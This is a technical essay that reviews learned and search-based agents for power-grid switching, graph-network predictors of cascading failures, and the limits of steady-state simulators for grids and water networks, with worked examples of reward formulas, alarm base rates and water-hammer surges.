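Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, examined this kind of search in detail at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. They used the grid from the first contest, which has 14 substations and 20 lines, and 1,004 four-week scenarios of 8,064 steps each. The search agent ran up to 250 simulations per decision. Fixed rules reconnected lines after an outage and restored the normal layout when every line was below 75% of its limit.

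| Agent | Average steps survived | Share of the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reactive agent (DQN) | 89 | 1.1% |
| Do nothing | 847 | 10.5% |
| Reactive agent that changes generation (PPO) | 1,670 | 20.7% |
| Reactive agent that switches (PPO) | 3,250 | 40.3% |
| The same, trained in stages | 4,130 | 51.2% |
| Best reactive agent (Rainbow PPO) | 7,403 | 91.8% |
| Search agent, original reward | 7,486 | 92.8% |
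| Search agent, survival reward | 7,937 | 98.4% |

Reactive agents choose from the present state without simulating what follows. The weakest one blacked out the grid much sooner than doing nothing would have. The best one, which also had some hand-written rules, had a survival time within 83 steps of that of the search agent with the original reward, or about seven hours in a four-week scenario. Survival times varied between scenarios with a standard deviation of more than 1,300 steps, so this gap is weak evidence that search is better.

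The change of reward made a larger difference. The original formula, from Dorfer and colleagues, was

$$R=e^{-u-0.5n},$$

where *n* is the number of disconnected lines and *u*, while no line is overloaded, is the amount by which the highest load exceeds 50% of its limit. In the four-node example, this gives the separate busbar 0.78 at the next step and the open switch only 0.72, although the separate busbar leads to a blackout. The survival reward is 1 for every step on which the grid is running and 0 after a blackout or an illegal action. Both actions then earn the same until the line trips, and only how long the grid lasts separates them. The researchers give a similar explanation: penalties for small changes in load can steer the search away from the action that saves the grid. A reward that combined four goals did much worse, averaging 4,484 steps.

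The 98.4% does not show how much of the gain came from searching, because the comparison includes no reactive agent trained with the same survival reward. The figures for the top three agents also somewhat overstate their performance, since they are the best points reached during training, averaged over four runs. The study is inconsistent about its test data: the text says these agents were tested on a held-out tenth of the scenarios, but the results caption refers to 101 "training" scenarios.

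Search also did well without a learned policy or value function to guide it, averaging 7,220 steps after 25 million training steps. The guided version reached 7,250 but needed far more training. A third version, which learned to estimate the value of each branch, was so slow that it completed only 20 to 30 million steps in 72 hours. Zetto and colleagues suggest that the agent's performance may come more from the search and the physical rules than from the learned policy. If so, engineers can inspect much of what produces that performance, since a simulator's equations are easier to read than a neural network's weights.

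The search agent needed about 40 million training steps, while the best reactive agent needed about 100,000. If each step represents five minutes on the grid, that is about 380 years of operation compared with less than one. A simulator can supply that much experience. Each decision still takes a lot of computation after training, because the agent continues to search.

### What planning and testing in the same simulator cannot show

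These results support only the claim that looking ahead prevents the overload cascades that Grid2Op represents. The planner cannot predict effects that the simulator omits, and the test cannot penalise the agent for missing them. For example, if the simulator used for planning and scoring did not model overvoltage relays, an agent would get full marks for an action that set off the 17 trips in the Iberian test grids.

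Grid2Op can use a second solver, which may calculate a slightly different flow on a line, but both solvers calculate a grid that has already settled, so neither shows what happens while it is settling. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) classes the learning-based work in this field, including a recent framework that adds a language model, as "steady-state". The five-node cascade that Schäfer, one of the Karlsruhe researchers, studied in 2017 would start and finish between two of Grid2Op's five-minute steps.

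The Karlsruhe search agent learned fastest when it received only line loads. Adding voltages and other measurements slowed it down, and the researchers suggest that the extra data acted as noise. But the test also shaped this result, because overloads are the main way to fail in this environment and voltage data is therefore of little use. Lightly loaded lines contributed to the 2025 blackout in Spain, and an agent that received only line loads would have treated them as a good sign.

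Survival is also a weaker goal than security. In the four-node example, the search correctly opens the switch, leaving 50 MW on each path. If line 1–2 then fails, all 100 MW moves to line 1–3, which can carry only 90 MW. The grid therefore violates the N-1 criterion as soon as the switch opens, but the survival reward does not penalise this unless a line fails. The Karlsruhe agent did better with a list of 203 actions that left out only duplicates than with a stricter list of 82 based on N-1, as one would expect on a test grid without random line failures. A real operator might prefer the stricter list and accept the lower score.

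The agents also start from better information than operators had in 2003. Dorfer and colleagues gave theirs complete and exact measurements. Grid2Op can add noise to measured flows and loads, but its standard noisy version still reports correctly whether each line is in service, which MISO's model got wrong in Ohio.

It is also unclear from the Karlsruhe study whether its agent searched using forecasts or, as in the search by Dorfer and colleagues, the scenario's true future demand and generation. If it used the true values, the same method would do worse than 98.4% when relying on forecasts.

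A more demanding test would let the agent plan in Grid2Op and then act in a detailed dynamic simulator with relays, voltage swings and a few incorrect line statuses. The drop in its score would roughly measure how much the planning simulator leaves out. The test would cover only the omissions its designers had thought of, but these would include the ones already known from past blackouts.

### Results on larger grids

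*Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (Dogoulis and Cordy, 2026) tested one method on three power grids and found that it did worse on larger ones. A learned model predicts the highest line load one step after each possible action, and the agent chooses among the actions with the lowest predictions. Each grid was tested on five unseen scenarios of 2,017 steps, or one week. The agent survived all 2,017 steps on the grid with 14 substations, 1,774 on the grid with 36, and 435 on the grid with 118. The largest grid was also harder because an opponent could disconnect up to three lines at once, while the agent could make only one change at a time.

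Their comparison agent for the smallest grid simulated every action one step ahead, took the best, and also survived all five weeks. Looking many steps ahead may therefore add little on that grid, at least over a week, in which case the Karlsruhe score would be a poor guide to the value of a long search. Results from small test sets also call for caution. *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Fabrizio, Losapio and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that did nothing on the same 14-substation grid lasted 998 steps on one set of ten scenarios and 647 on another.

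Speed is the main argument for replacing the simulator with a learned prediction. On the 36-substation grid, simulating all 66,978 possible actions took about 184 milliseconds per step on average. Dogoulis and Cordy's method took less than 1 millisecond and earned about 95% as much reward. On the 118-substation grid, however, an adapted version of the 2023 contest winner survived 718 steps using switching alone, compared with 435 for the learned method.

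Agents last longer when they combine switching with changes to generation. Dorfer and colleagues' combined agent survived 82.1% of steps, compared with 74.5% for one that only adjusted generation, and it needed 60% less adjustment. *Multi-Agent System Improved from L2RPN2023 Challenge Victory* describes a system that controls switching, generation and batteries, and runs about 70 simulations per step. Its best version completed 150 of 208 week-long scenarios. Its longest decision took about seven seconds, which is fast enough when an overloaded line has ten minutes before it trips. But it failed in more than a quarter of the scenarios, which no grid operator could accept from an agent acting alone.

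### What grid operators use

Operators have adopted the idea of searching a simulator, but a person still decides whether to switch. In *Network Topology Optimisation*, NESO, the company that runs Britain's grid, expects such tools to support operators' decisions daily. NESO also found that current products remain in test environments or play a limited role in control rooms, and that full AC power-flow calculations are still too slow for use within the day. The German research project *InnOpTEM* developed four approaches for the transmission grid, one of which uses several learning agents, and also presents them mainly as decision support for now.

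TenneT, the Dutch operator that was E.ON Netz's neighbour in 2006, has gone further than most. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe software that plans switching for the next day on part of the 110-kilovolt grid with nine controllable substations. Operators run their security analysis the evening before, so the tool can take about an hour. It works in stages:

1. It calculates the flows for every permitted layout and hour with DC power flow, including the loss of single elements.
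2. It keeps the layouts that stay within limits for the longest stretches of the day.
3. It builds plans from them that trade off line loads against the amount of switching, and selects 20 to 30 varied ones.
4. It checks those plans with full AC power flow in the commercial simulator that TenneT uses for its normal operations.
5. An operator compares the results and chooses.

The fourth stage partly addresses the problem of planning and testing in one simulator. A plan made with the fast model must pass a test in a different model, which can reveal an error in the DC approximation before any switching. Both models still describe a settled grid, though. The operator provides a further check, using information the software did not have.

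TenneT has since tested whether such searches miss good plans. In *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) used real data from a heavily congested day on the Dutch grid. Their exact method finds every best trade-off, within set limits, between line load, complexity, number of switches and time away from the normal layout. It ran in under three minutes after the flow calculations and found plans with few switches and no overloads that an evolutionary search had missed. The exact search is feasible because it treats hours with the same layout as one block, so it only has to decide when to switch and to which layout. For planning a day ahead on a limited set of layouts, an exact method may leave little need for a learned agent. Groeneveld and colleagues caution that a plan that passes their DC N-1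 check may still fail on voltage, dynamic stability or protection.

Faster calculation may make fuller checks practical. IT Brief UK's *TenneT Netherlands deploys ReFlow for faster grid checks* (2026) reports that a new in-house platform runs TenneT's standard security processes at least ten times faster.

Swissgrid, the Swiss grid operator, has fully automated a different task. Its AI tool decides how much reserve power is needed to balance supply and demand, and activates it without human approval. Balancing errors soon show up in the measurements, and the next activation can usually correct them. Switching is riskier to automate because a wrong switch can trip a line within seconds, as happened at Landesbergen.

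## Learned predictors of grid failures

An agent that simulates every action before taking it soon runs out of time on a large grid. *Benefits and Challenges of Dynamic Modelling of Cascading Failures in Power Systems* (2022) reports running times for a simulator that tracks generator frequency and relays through a cascade. On a test grid with 200 buses (the points where lines, generators and customers connect), simulating 1,000 double outages took 14.8 hours on a desktop computer, or about 53 seconds each. A grid with 2,000 buses has more than two million possible double outages, so simulating them all would take over three years even at 53 seconds each. Lengthening the time step from 0.01 to 0.3 seconds only cut the 1,000 runs from 20.3 to 12.5 hours, but the simulator then skipped some events, and its estimate of the average loss of demand fell by 17%.

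Researchers have built surrogates fast enough to evaluate two million cases in under three hours, at 5 milliseconds per case. However, their training data comes from simplified simulators, their accuracy drops on unfamiliar grids, and dangerous actions are probably so rare that most of their alarms would be false.

### How a graph neural network passes information along lines

An ordinary neural network takes a fixed list of inputs, so one built for a grid with 186 lines cannot run on a grid with 411. A graph neural network avoids this by applying the same small calculation at every point of the grid. Each point holds a list of numbers, which starts as measurements such as flow and voltage. In each layer of the network, every point combines its own numbers with those of its neighbours. De Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2025), in *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control*,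 use this common rule:

$$h_{u,k+1}=\sigma\Big(W_{\text{self},k}\,h_{u,k}+W_{\text{neighbour},k}\sum_{v\in N(u)}h_{v,k}+b_k\Big)$$

Here *h*ᵤ,ₖ is the list at point *u* after *k* layers, and *N*(*u*) is the set of the neighbours of *u*. Training sets the weights *W* and the constants *b*, and σ is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

In the four-node network from the Landesbergen example, with nodes 2 and 3 apart, we can treat each line as a point and call two lines neighbours if they meet at a node. Each line starts with the number 1 if it has tripped and 0 if it has not. Suppose a line's own number has a weight of 1, its neighbours' numbers have a weight of 0.5, and *b* is 0. If line 1–2 trips, the numbers change as follows.

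| Line | Start | After one layer | After two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2–4 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1–3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3–4 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Line 3–4 shares no endpoint with line 1–2, so the trip changes line 3–4's number only in the second layer. A final step turns each line's numbers into a prediction for that line, such as its flow or probability of tripping, or combines all the lines' numbers into one prediction for the whole grid.

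A graph neural network with three layers can use information only from lines up to three steps away when it represents a line, but real outages often have effects further off. *Obtaining statistics of cascading line outages spreading in an electric transmission network* (2015) found that a substantial fraction of outages in utility records did not spread to nearby lines. The limit matters less when the inputs are flows calculated after the outage, because those flows already include its distant effects.

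The choice of links matters too. De Jong and colleagues point out that the usual graph links only equipment that is currently connected, so two separate busbars in a substation have no link between them, even though an action could join them, as it did at Landesbergen. They added links for possible connections and trained networks to imitate a simulation-based agent on a grid with 14 substations. On line outages included in the training data, the network with the extra links did best, followed by the ordinary neural network and then the graph network without the extra links. On two outages left out of the training data, both graph networks held up better than the ordinary one.

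### Predicting a cascade's size from its first four steps

Biswas and Naeini combined a graph network with a language model in *Foundation Models Meet Power Grid Topology for Cascade Prediction* (October 2026). They simulated 30,000 cascades on each of two standard test grids, with 118 and 300 buses. Every cascade began with two line failures. The simulator then recalculated the DC power flow after each trip and tripped one overloaded line at a time until no line was overloaded.

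The graph network receives the flow on every line after each of the first four steps. The language model, a version of Meta's LLaMA 3 with eight billion parameters, receives the same flows as text, along with summary figures such as the number of failed lines. A separate small network combines the two predictions, giving each a weight between 20% and 80%. The output is one of four severity classes: up to 10% of lines failed, 10 to 30%, 30 to 60%, or more than 60%.

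Biswas and Naeini score the result with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct, and recall is the share of the real cases in that class that it finds:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

| Model | F1, 118 buses | F1, 300 buses | Accuracy when moved from 118 to 300 buses | The same, after 1,000 labelled cases |
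|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Graph network alone | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Language model alone, with summary figures | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Both combined | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

On the smaller grid, the combined model only matched a random forest, a much simpler method that averages many decision trees. On the larger grid, it was clearly better on average, but it recognised only 79% of the very large cascades and put the rest in a milder class.

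The graph network's accuracy on the 300-bus grid was 0.72, compared with 0.44 for always choosing the most common class. The grid was not entirely new to the network, because its training had used unlabelled data from that grid. Raising the accuracy to 0.83 took 1,000 labelled cases from the same grid. A DC simulator can produce these with little computation, so calibration seems reasonable for any operator with a model of its own grid.

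An agent cannot use the model to vet an action beforehand, because the model's input is the first four steps of the cascade that the action would cause. In a sample case from Biswas and Naeini, five lines had already failed by the fourth step. An agent could simulate those steps and pass them to the model, but by then it might as well let the DC simulator finish. The model would be more useful as a warning during a slow cascade like the one in Ohio in 2003. Even there, its inputs would have arrived late, because the cascade spread out of control with the loss of the fourth high-voltage line, and they would have been wrong, because the operators had missed the loss of the first.

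### Predicting from the state before the cascade

*Physics-Informed Graph Neural Jump ODEs for Cascading Failure Prediction in Power Grids* (Sevak, Jadhav and Bui, March 2026) presents a model that an agent could use before acting. The model takes a steady-state AC power flow, with each element of the initial outage marked, and predicts which lines will trip, which buses will lose supply, and what share of demand the cascade will cut off. The paper is inconsistent about whether the power flow is from before or after the initial outage. If it is from after, the agent must run a power-flow calculation for each initial outage it considers before it can use the model.

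Training used 20,000 simulated cases on each of two grids, one with 24 buses and one with 118. On the larger grid, a simulated line trips immediately if its load exceeds 120% of its rating, and after two or three rounds if the load is between 95% and 120%. The model is "physics-informed" because training penalises it when the power flowing into a bus does not match the power flowing out.

On the 118-bus grid, the model scored 0.991 out of 1 for predicting line failures, on a measure of precision across all levels of recall. It explained 95.1% of the variation in lost demand, compared with 85.8% without the physics penalty. A network that processed each line separately, without message passing, still scored 0.946 on line failures, so failures on this grid may be largely predictable from how heavily loaded each line is. On the 24-bus grid, the full model scored 0.868 and the simpler network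 scored 0.494, so the rest of the design clearly helped there.

Another version of the model predicts the cascade round by round. It explained less of the variation in lost demand, 72.8%, because errors in one round carried into the next, even though no cascade on the 118-bus grid lasted more than two rounds. The rounds also don't correspond to seconds, so an agent couldn't use them to work out how much time it had to intervene. The component meant to describe how power redistributes between trips takes a single step over an abstract interval, so it cannot reproduce an overshoot like the one that blacked out the five-node grid.

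The model makes a prediction in about 5 milliseconds on a graphics processor, 100 to 400 times faster than the simulator. Sevak and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator leaves out hidden relay faults, operators' actions and automatic remedial schemes. They also describe a test of "cross-simulator generalization", in which the model scored 0.996 on data from another simulator after they retrained it on that data. The test shows that the design can learn from either simulator, but it doesn't show that a model trained on one can predict the results of the other.

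### Neural power flow outside its training data

Other surrogates replace only the power-flow calculation and leave the cascade logic to ordinary code. In *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow*, Sanghi, Bhagavathula and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models work on a larger grid than those they were trained on. They trained three graph networks on grids with 30, 57 and 118 buses and tested them on one with 500.

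Their main tool was a training objective that needs no solved examples. For each bus *i*, it takes the mismatch ΔSᵢ between the power that should enter the grid there and the power that the predicted voltages imply. It then averages the size of the mismatch over all *n* buses:

$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\Delta S_i\right|$$

If a power station should feed 100 MW into the grid at a bus but the predicted voltages imply 95 MW, the mismatch is 5 MW. Training the models to reduce this mismatch improved two of the three on the 500-bus grid. The third already had a similar term in its objective. Randomly varying the electrical properties of the lines during training cut one model's error by up to 54.6%. Training on all three small grids together did no better than training on the largest alone, and removing extra lines and generators at random sometimes made the results worse.

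None of this closed the average gap to models trained directly on the 500-bus grid. The average also understated how severe the failures were. In one setting, the mean mismatch was 17, but the worst bus had a mismatch of 775. A single error that large matters to an agent because a cascade can start at one line. However, the best model with varied line properties almost matched direct training on its worst bus, so the problem may be solvable for some designs.

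An agent could also use the mismatch to check new predictions, because it can calculate the mismatch without knowing the right answer. If the mismatch is large at any bus, the agent could discard the prediction and run an ordinary solver for that case. Sanghi and colleagues do not test this use, which would catch violations of the power-flow equations but not the omission of a relay.

### How reliable the simulated cascades are

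A surrogate leaves out whatever its simulator leaves out. Training on real outage records would not fully replace training on a simulator, because, as *A Markovian influence graph formed from utility line outage data* (2019) points out, records cannot show what an untried remedy would have done.

*Optimal Design and Cascading Failure Evaluation of Remedial Action Schemes* (2023) notes that cascade simulators built on DC power flow model neither voltages nor the transients before a grid settles. In the training data that Biswas and Naeini used, no generator could trip on high voltage, so even a surrogate that matched every label would not have flagged the measures that raised the voltage in Spain in 2025. Sevak and colleagues used AC power flow, but a bus in their simulator fails only when its voltage is too low.

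Tripping one line at a time is also an assumption. Real relays act sooner on heavier overloads, and load shedding or changes in generation may relieve the other lines before their relays act. In the 2022 study of dynamic modelling, a static simulator that tripped all overloaded lines together produced longer cascades than the study's own simulator. Tripping lines one at a time avoids that error, but someone still has to decide which overloaded line trips first.

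Anyone who simulates overloads on the 118- and 300-bus test grids has to make up the line limits, because the original data has none. *Benchmarking and Validation of Cascading Failure Analysis Tools* (Bialek, Ciapessoni, Cirio and colleagues, 2016), a paper by a working group of the engineering association IEEE, traces these grids to the American Midwest of the early 1960s. Engineers designed them for testing power-flow programs.

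When researchers give two simulators the same initial outages, the usual measure of agreement is the overlap between the sets of lines that trip afterwards:

$$R=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i\in C}\frac{|A_i\cap B_i|}{|A_i\cup B_i|}$$

*C* is the set of initial outages, and *A*ᵢ and *B*ᵢ are the sets of lines that trip in each simulator after outage *i*. If lines 1, 2 and 3 trip in one simulator and lines 2, 3 and 4 trip in the other, two of the four lines trip in both, so the overlap is 0.5.

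*Dynamic Modeling of Cascading Failure in Power Systems* (2014) compared a DC simulator with a dynamic one on a 2,383-bus model of the Polish grid, using 336 double outages already known to cause large cascades. The overlap between the trips in the two simulators was 0.19 overall and 0.35 for the first ten trips. The paper says the models "largely agreed" at first, which seems to overstate the match. Average lost demand was about 3,000 MW in the DC simulator and 23,900 MW in the dynamic one. Part of that gap is a numerical artefact, because the dynamic simulator counts any area it cannot solve as blacked out.

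Cotilla-Sanchez (2024), in *Modeling Cascading Failures in Power Systems*, repeated the comparison on a 73-bus grid and found an overlap of 0.56 after double outages and 0.17 after triple outages. Simulators of the same type also disagree. Ciapessoni, Cirio and colleagues (2018), in *Benchmarking Quasi-Steady State Cascading Outage Analysis Methodologies*, ran several widely used steady-state tools on one grid and concluded that the choice of tool could change an engineer's recommendations.

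Simulators match real outages mostly in their statistics. Bialek and colleagues report that the OPA simulator reasonably matched the sizes of blackouts and the spread of line outages in the western United States. They consider an exact match with a particular blackout too strict a test, because even the real grid can respond differently on two similar days. Statistical agreement is a fair standard for estimating long-run risk, but an agent needs to know what one action will do today. In Cotilla-Sanchez's comparison, the two simulators produced similar distributions of the number of lines tripped, but the average overlap between the sets of lines they tripped was only 0.27. Either simulator could therefore match real outage statistics and still be wrong about the effect of a particular action.

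DC and AC power flow calculations disagree least at the start of a cascade. *Comparing Different Models for Investigating Cascading Failures in Power Systems* (2017) found similar flows from both for two steps, but the AC calculation failed to find a solution at the third. A label for whether an overload cascade begins is therefore more trustworthy than a label for whether 25% or 35% of lines eventually fail. It is also what an agent most needs, since the agent wants to avoid starting a cascade of any size. The 2023 study of remedial schemes counts the grid as failed once 10% of buses have separated from the main part, so its result also depends less on the later steps that DC power flow describes badly.

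### One dangerous action in 10,000

Training data usually contains a far higher share of disasters than ordinary operation does. In the data from Biswas and Naeini, about 90% of the cases are cascades in which more than 10% of the lines fail. In the 2014 study of the Polish grid, 1,081 of 1,200 random double outages (90%) caused no further event. Oversampling disasters makes sense for training, but scores on such data do not measure how often an alarm will be right in use.

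Suppose one proposed action in 10,000 is dangerous, and a detector catches 99% of dangerous actions but raises a false alarm on 1% of safe ones. A million proposed actions would then give these results:

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| No alarm | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The detector misses one dangerous action and raises about 10,000 false alarms. For a share π of dangerous actions, a catch rate *r* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the chance that an alarm is right is

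$$P(\text{dangerous}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

Just under 1% of the alarms here would be right, compared with 99% in a balanced test set, where half the actions are dangerous. The same detector would have an F1 score of 0.99 in the balanced test and 0.02 in use. Accuracy is also a poor guide, because a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 99.99% of the time. For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

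### Screening with a surrogate and confirming with a simulator

Defenders of surrogates can reply that nobody has to act on an alarm before checking it. The surrogate screens all the actions, and a slower simulator checks the ones it flags. At 53 seconds each, simulating a million actions would take one desktop computer about 20 months, while simulating the 10,098 flagged actions would take about six days, or about an hour with 150 computers. False alarms then use computing time but do not block useful actions.

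Simulating only the flagged actions cannot catch a dangerous action that the surrogate missed. If there is one such action among a million unflagged ones, simulating 10,000 of them at random has about a 1% chance of including it. Even one miss can matter, because an agent does not choose among unflagged actions at random. It looks for a cheap action that seems to solve the problem, and a dangerous one can fit that description, as the coupling at Landesbergen did.

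An agent can narrow this gap by always simulating the action it chooses, whether or not the surrogate flagged it, which adds only one run per decision. However, the N-1 check of that action on the western North American model would take 11 days on one computer, even at 53 seconds per line. The agent may therefore need the surrogate again to choose which failures to simulate, and the surrogate can miss one there too. Lowering the alarm threshold would reduce these misses but require more simulations.

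The simulator used to check a surrogate's predictions should also be more detailed than the one that supplied its training data, much as TenneT checks its DC-based plans with AC power flow. If both simulators lack overvoltage relays, a confirmed prediction shows only that the surrogate correctly copied the simulator it was trained on.

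## Water networks: pressure waves that ordinary simulators leave out

Many of the simulators that supply training data for grid surrogates treat the grid as settled after every trip. Ordinary water-network software makes a similar simplification, so it leaves out one of the quickest ways an agent can damage a pipe. Closing a valve in two seconds produces the same final flows as closing it in a minute, but the pressure wave from the fast closure can burst a main before the flows settle.

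### What EPANET calculates

Many utilities use EPANET, a free simulator from the US Environmental Protection Agency. According to its *Introduction*, EPANET tracks the flow in each pipe, the pressure at each junction and the water level in each tank over many time steps. It works with head, the height to which water would rise in an open tube. Ten metres of head is about 1 bar of pressure.

At each time step, the program solves two sets of equations together. The flow into every junction must equal the flow out, including what customers use. Along each pipe, head must fall by an amount that depends on the flow, which EPANET's *Analysis Algorithms* gives as

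$$H_i-H_j=r\,Q^{\,n}+m\,Q^2.$$

Here *H* is the head at each end, *Q* the flow, *r* the pipe's resistance, *n* an exponent close to 2, and *m* the extra loss at bends and fittings.

Suppose two parallel pipes bring 90 litres per second to a district, and the second has four times the resistance of the first. The head loss is the same in both, so with *n* = 2 and no extra losses, the first carries 60 litres per second and the second 30. If that loss is 3 m and an agent closes the first pipe, the flow in the second triples and its loss rises ninefold, to 27 m. The district's head therefore drops by 24 m, for example from 40 m to 16 m. This assumes customers still draw the full 90 litres per second. EPANET can also model demand that falls with pressure, and an agent needs that setting to predict who will run short.

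This kind of calculation could have prevented an incident in Washington in July 2018. DC Water (2018), the city's utility, reported that an operator opened a valve separating two pressure zones. Pressure in the upper zone fell from about 95 pounds per square inch to between 40 and 45, probably affecting more than 100,000 people. Alarms appeared within minutes, but the valve stayed open for over an hour. Because the pressures settled at new values, a steady-state simulation of the open valve would have shown the drop. DC Water proposed that a supervisor approve any opening of such a valve.

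EPANET updates tank levels between time steps. A typical step is one hour, according to tbn2net's *EPANET*, a copy of the program's help text. In that time, a pump that adds 50 litres per second to a tank with a floor area of 500 square metres raises its level by 36 cm.

GlobalSpec's *Water Distribution Systems Handbook* chapter on ordinary simulators describes them as analysing successive periods of steady flow, and leaves surges to separate programs. In each period, the flow into a pipe always equals the flow out, as if water had no momentum and could not compress. Shortening the step from an hour to a second would therefore produce 3,600 steady states for each simulated hour, but no pressure waves.

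### The surge from a sudden stop

When a valve at the end of a pipe shuts instantly, only the water next to it stops at first. The water behind it keeps moving, compressing the stopped water and stretching the pipe wall. The boundary between moving and stopped water travels back up the pipe as a pressure wave, at a speed *a* of around 1,000 metres per second in many metal pipes.

In a short time Δ*t*, the wave stops a length *a*Δ*t* of water. In a pipe of cross-section *A*, that water has a mass of ρ*Aa*Δ*t*, where ρ is its density, and its velocity falls by Δ*V*. The extra pressure Δ*p* supplies the force, and force multiplied by time equals the change in momentum:

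$$\Delta p\,A\,\Delta t=\rho A\,a\,\Delta t\,\Delta V,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta p=\rho\,a\,\Delta V.$$

Dividing by ρ*g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, converts the pressure into head and gives Joukowsky's relation:

$$\Delta H=\frac{a\,\Delta V}{g}$$

With a wave speed of 1,000 m/s, stopping water that moves at 1 m/s raises the head by 1,000 × 1 / 9.81, or about 102 m. This adds roughly 10 bar to the normal pressure.

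The length of the pipe determines which closures count as sudden. If a reservoir feeds the valve through 2 km of pipe, the wave reaches the reservoir after 2 seconds. The reservoir holds its own pressure constant, so it sends back a wave that relieves the pressure, and this reaches the valve after another 2 seconds. Any closure faster than 4 seconds (2*L*/*a* for a pipe of length *L*) therefore produces the full 102 m. If the flow slows evenly over a longer time *T*, relief arrives before the water has stopped. Ignoring friction, the largest rise is then

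$$\Delta H=\frac{2LV}{gT}.$$

| Time over which the flow stops | Largest rise in head | Final state in EPANET |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 102 m | No flow, reservoir head at the valve |
| 4 seconds | 102 m | The same |
| 8 seconds | 51 m | The same |
| 40 seconds | 10 m | The same |

The time in the first column can be shorter than the time the valve takes to move. Many valves have little effect on the flow until they are nearly shut, so a valve that takes 40 seconds to close can stop most of the water in the last few seconds.

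When a pump stops suddenly, the pressure near it drops before it spikes. The US military manual *TM 5-813-9* describes the sequence at a typical pumping station. The water in the pipeline keeps moving away from the pump, leaving low pressure behind. The water then slows, reverses and hits the check valves, which have closed to prevent backflow. The pressure spikes about six seconds after the pump stops, so an agent that checked it after three seconds would see only the drop.

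### Burst mains in Adelaide and suction in Canada

On 7 March 2016, a 450 mm cast-iron water main burst in four places in the suburbs of Adelaide. The water minister reported the utility's findings to the Parliament of South Australia (*SA Water Infrastructure*, 2016). Workers draining a storage tank at a treatment plant for inspection and cleaning appeared to have operated the valves in the wrong order. This caused a pressure surge that probably burst the main further along. The minister said the bursts affected about 40 properties and flooded seven of them inside.

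EPANET could have calculated the settled state after each valve movement, but not the surges between those states. The minister's account does not give the valve timings or pressures, so nobody can check from it whether a transient simulator would have predicted the bursts. The order of valve movements also mattered at the Red Hill fuel depot in Hawaii, where a surge caused damage in 2021. Brockenbrough's *Assess Tank 20 Piping for Return to Service* attributes that surge mainly to staff disregarding the proper valve sequence.

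*Negative pressures in full-scale distribution system* (Besner, Ebacher and colleagues, 2010) shows in more detail what happens when pumps stop, using measurements from a Canadian water network that supplies about 380,000 people. The network has no storage tanks outside its treatment plants, so little can hold up the pressure when the pumps fail. For 17 months, sensors at up to 12 places at a time recorded the pressure one to four times a second.

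They recorded 18 events in which pressure fell below atmospheric pressure. Four of these reached more than one sensor, and in all four a power failure had stopped the pumps at a treatment plant. In one event, the head at the plant fell from 63 m to 3.5 m. By Joukowsky's relation, stopping a flow of just 0.55 m/s in a single cast-iron main would cause such a drop. Pressure at the plant typically took two to three minutes to recover, and places on higher ground had negative pressure for 30 to 60 seconds.

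Negative pressure can draw dirty water in through leaks, or through air valves in flooded underground chambers. The researchers found *E. coli*, a sign of faecal contamination, in 67% of water samples from such chambers and 7% of soil samples from around the pipes. They did not observe any of this water entering the mains. In their simulation of one pump failure, 79 litres entered through leaks at 1,057 points or, if the air-valve chambers were flooded, 190 litres entered through eight valves. Studies in the 1990s had linked tap water from this network to stomach illness, and the researchers treat intrusion as a possible but unproven explanation.

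An agent that checked the pressure once a minute could have missed most of such an event. A model trained on those readings could not learn the wave, because the data would contain at most one or two points from it.

### What a transient simulator needs

Transient simulators include the momentum of the water and the stretch of the pipe. TSNet's *Transient Modeling Framework* documents an open-source example. It can start from an EPANET network file, and divides each pipe into short lengths. Apart from terms for friction and the slope of the pipe, the equation it solves along a path that moves with the wave is

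$$\frac{dH}{dt}=-\frac{a}{g}\,\frac{dV}{dt}.$$

When velocity falls by Δ*V*, head therefore rises by *a*Δ*V*/*g*, which is Joukowsky's relation again. A matching equation describes waves travelling the other way.

If pipes are divided into 100 m lengths and pressure waves travel at 1,000 m/s, each time step lasts 0.1 seconds. Simulating five minutes in a 1,600 km network, the size of the Canadian one, would then take 3,000 steps for each of about 16,000 lengths, or 48 million small calculations. That is modest for one simulation, but short pipes require shorter steps, and an agent comparing hundreds of valve sequences would have to run a separate simulation for each.

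Getting the right data is harder, because the simulation requires the wave speed in every pipe, which depends on the pipe's material and condition and on any air in the water. Besner and colleagues had to assume typical values, from 300 m/s for PVC to 1,200 m/s for ductile iron. At those speeds, suddenly stopping a 1 m/s flow causes a surge of 31 m of head in the PVC pipe and 122 m in the iron one. They also lacked the pipes' real internal diameters, the sizes of the air valves and accurate demand at each point, since the network had no customer meters. Their software was limited to 20,000 pipes, so they simplified a utility's model from 32,266 links to 19,044.

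The resulting model matched the measured drops fairly well while pressure stayed positive. Where pressure went negative, the model overestimated the drop, and in some places it predicted that the water column would break apart, though sensor readings showed that it had not. Halving the wave speed in cast-iron pipes gave the best fit and reduced the estimated intrusion to 44 litres through leaks, or 20 litres through two flooded valves.

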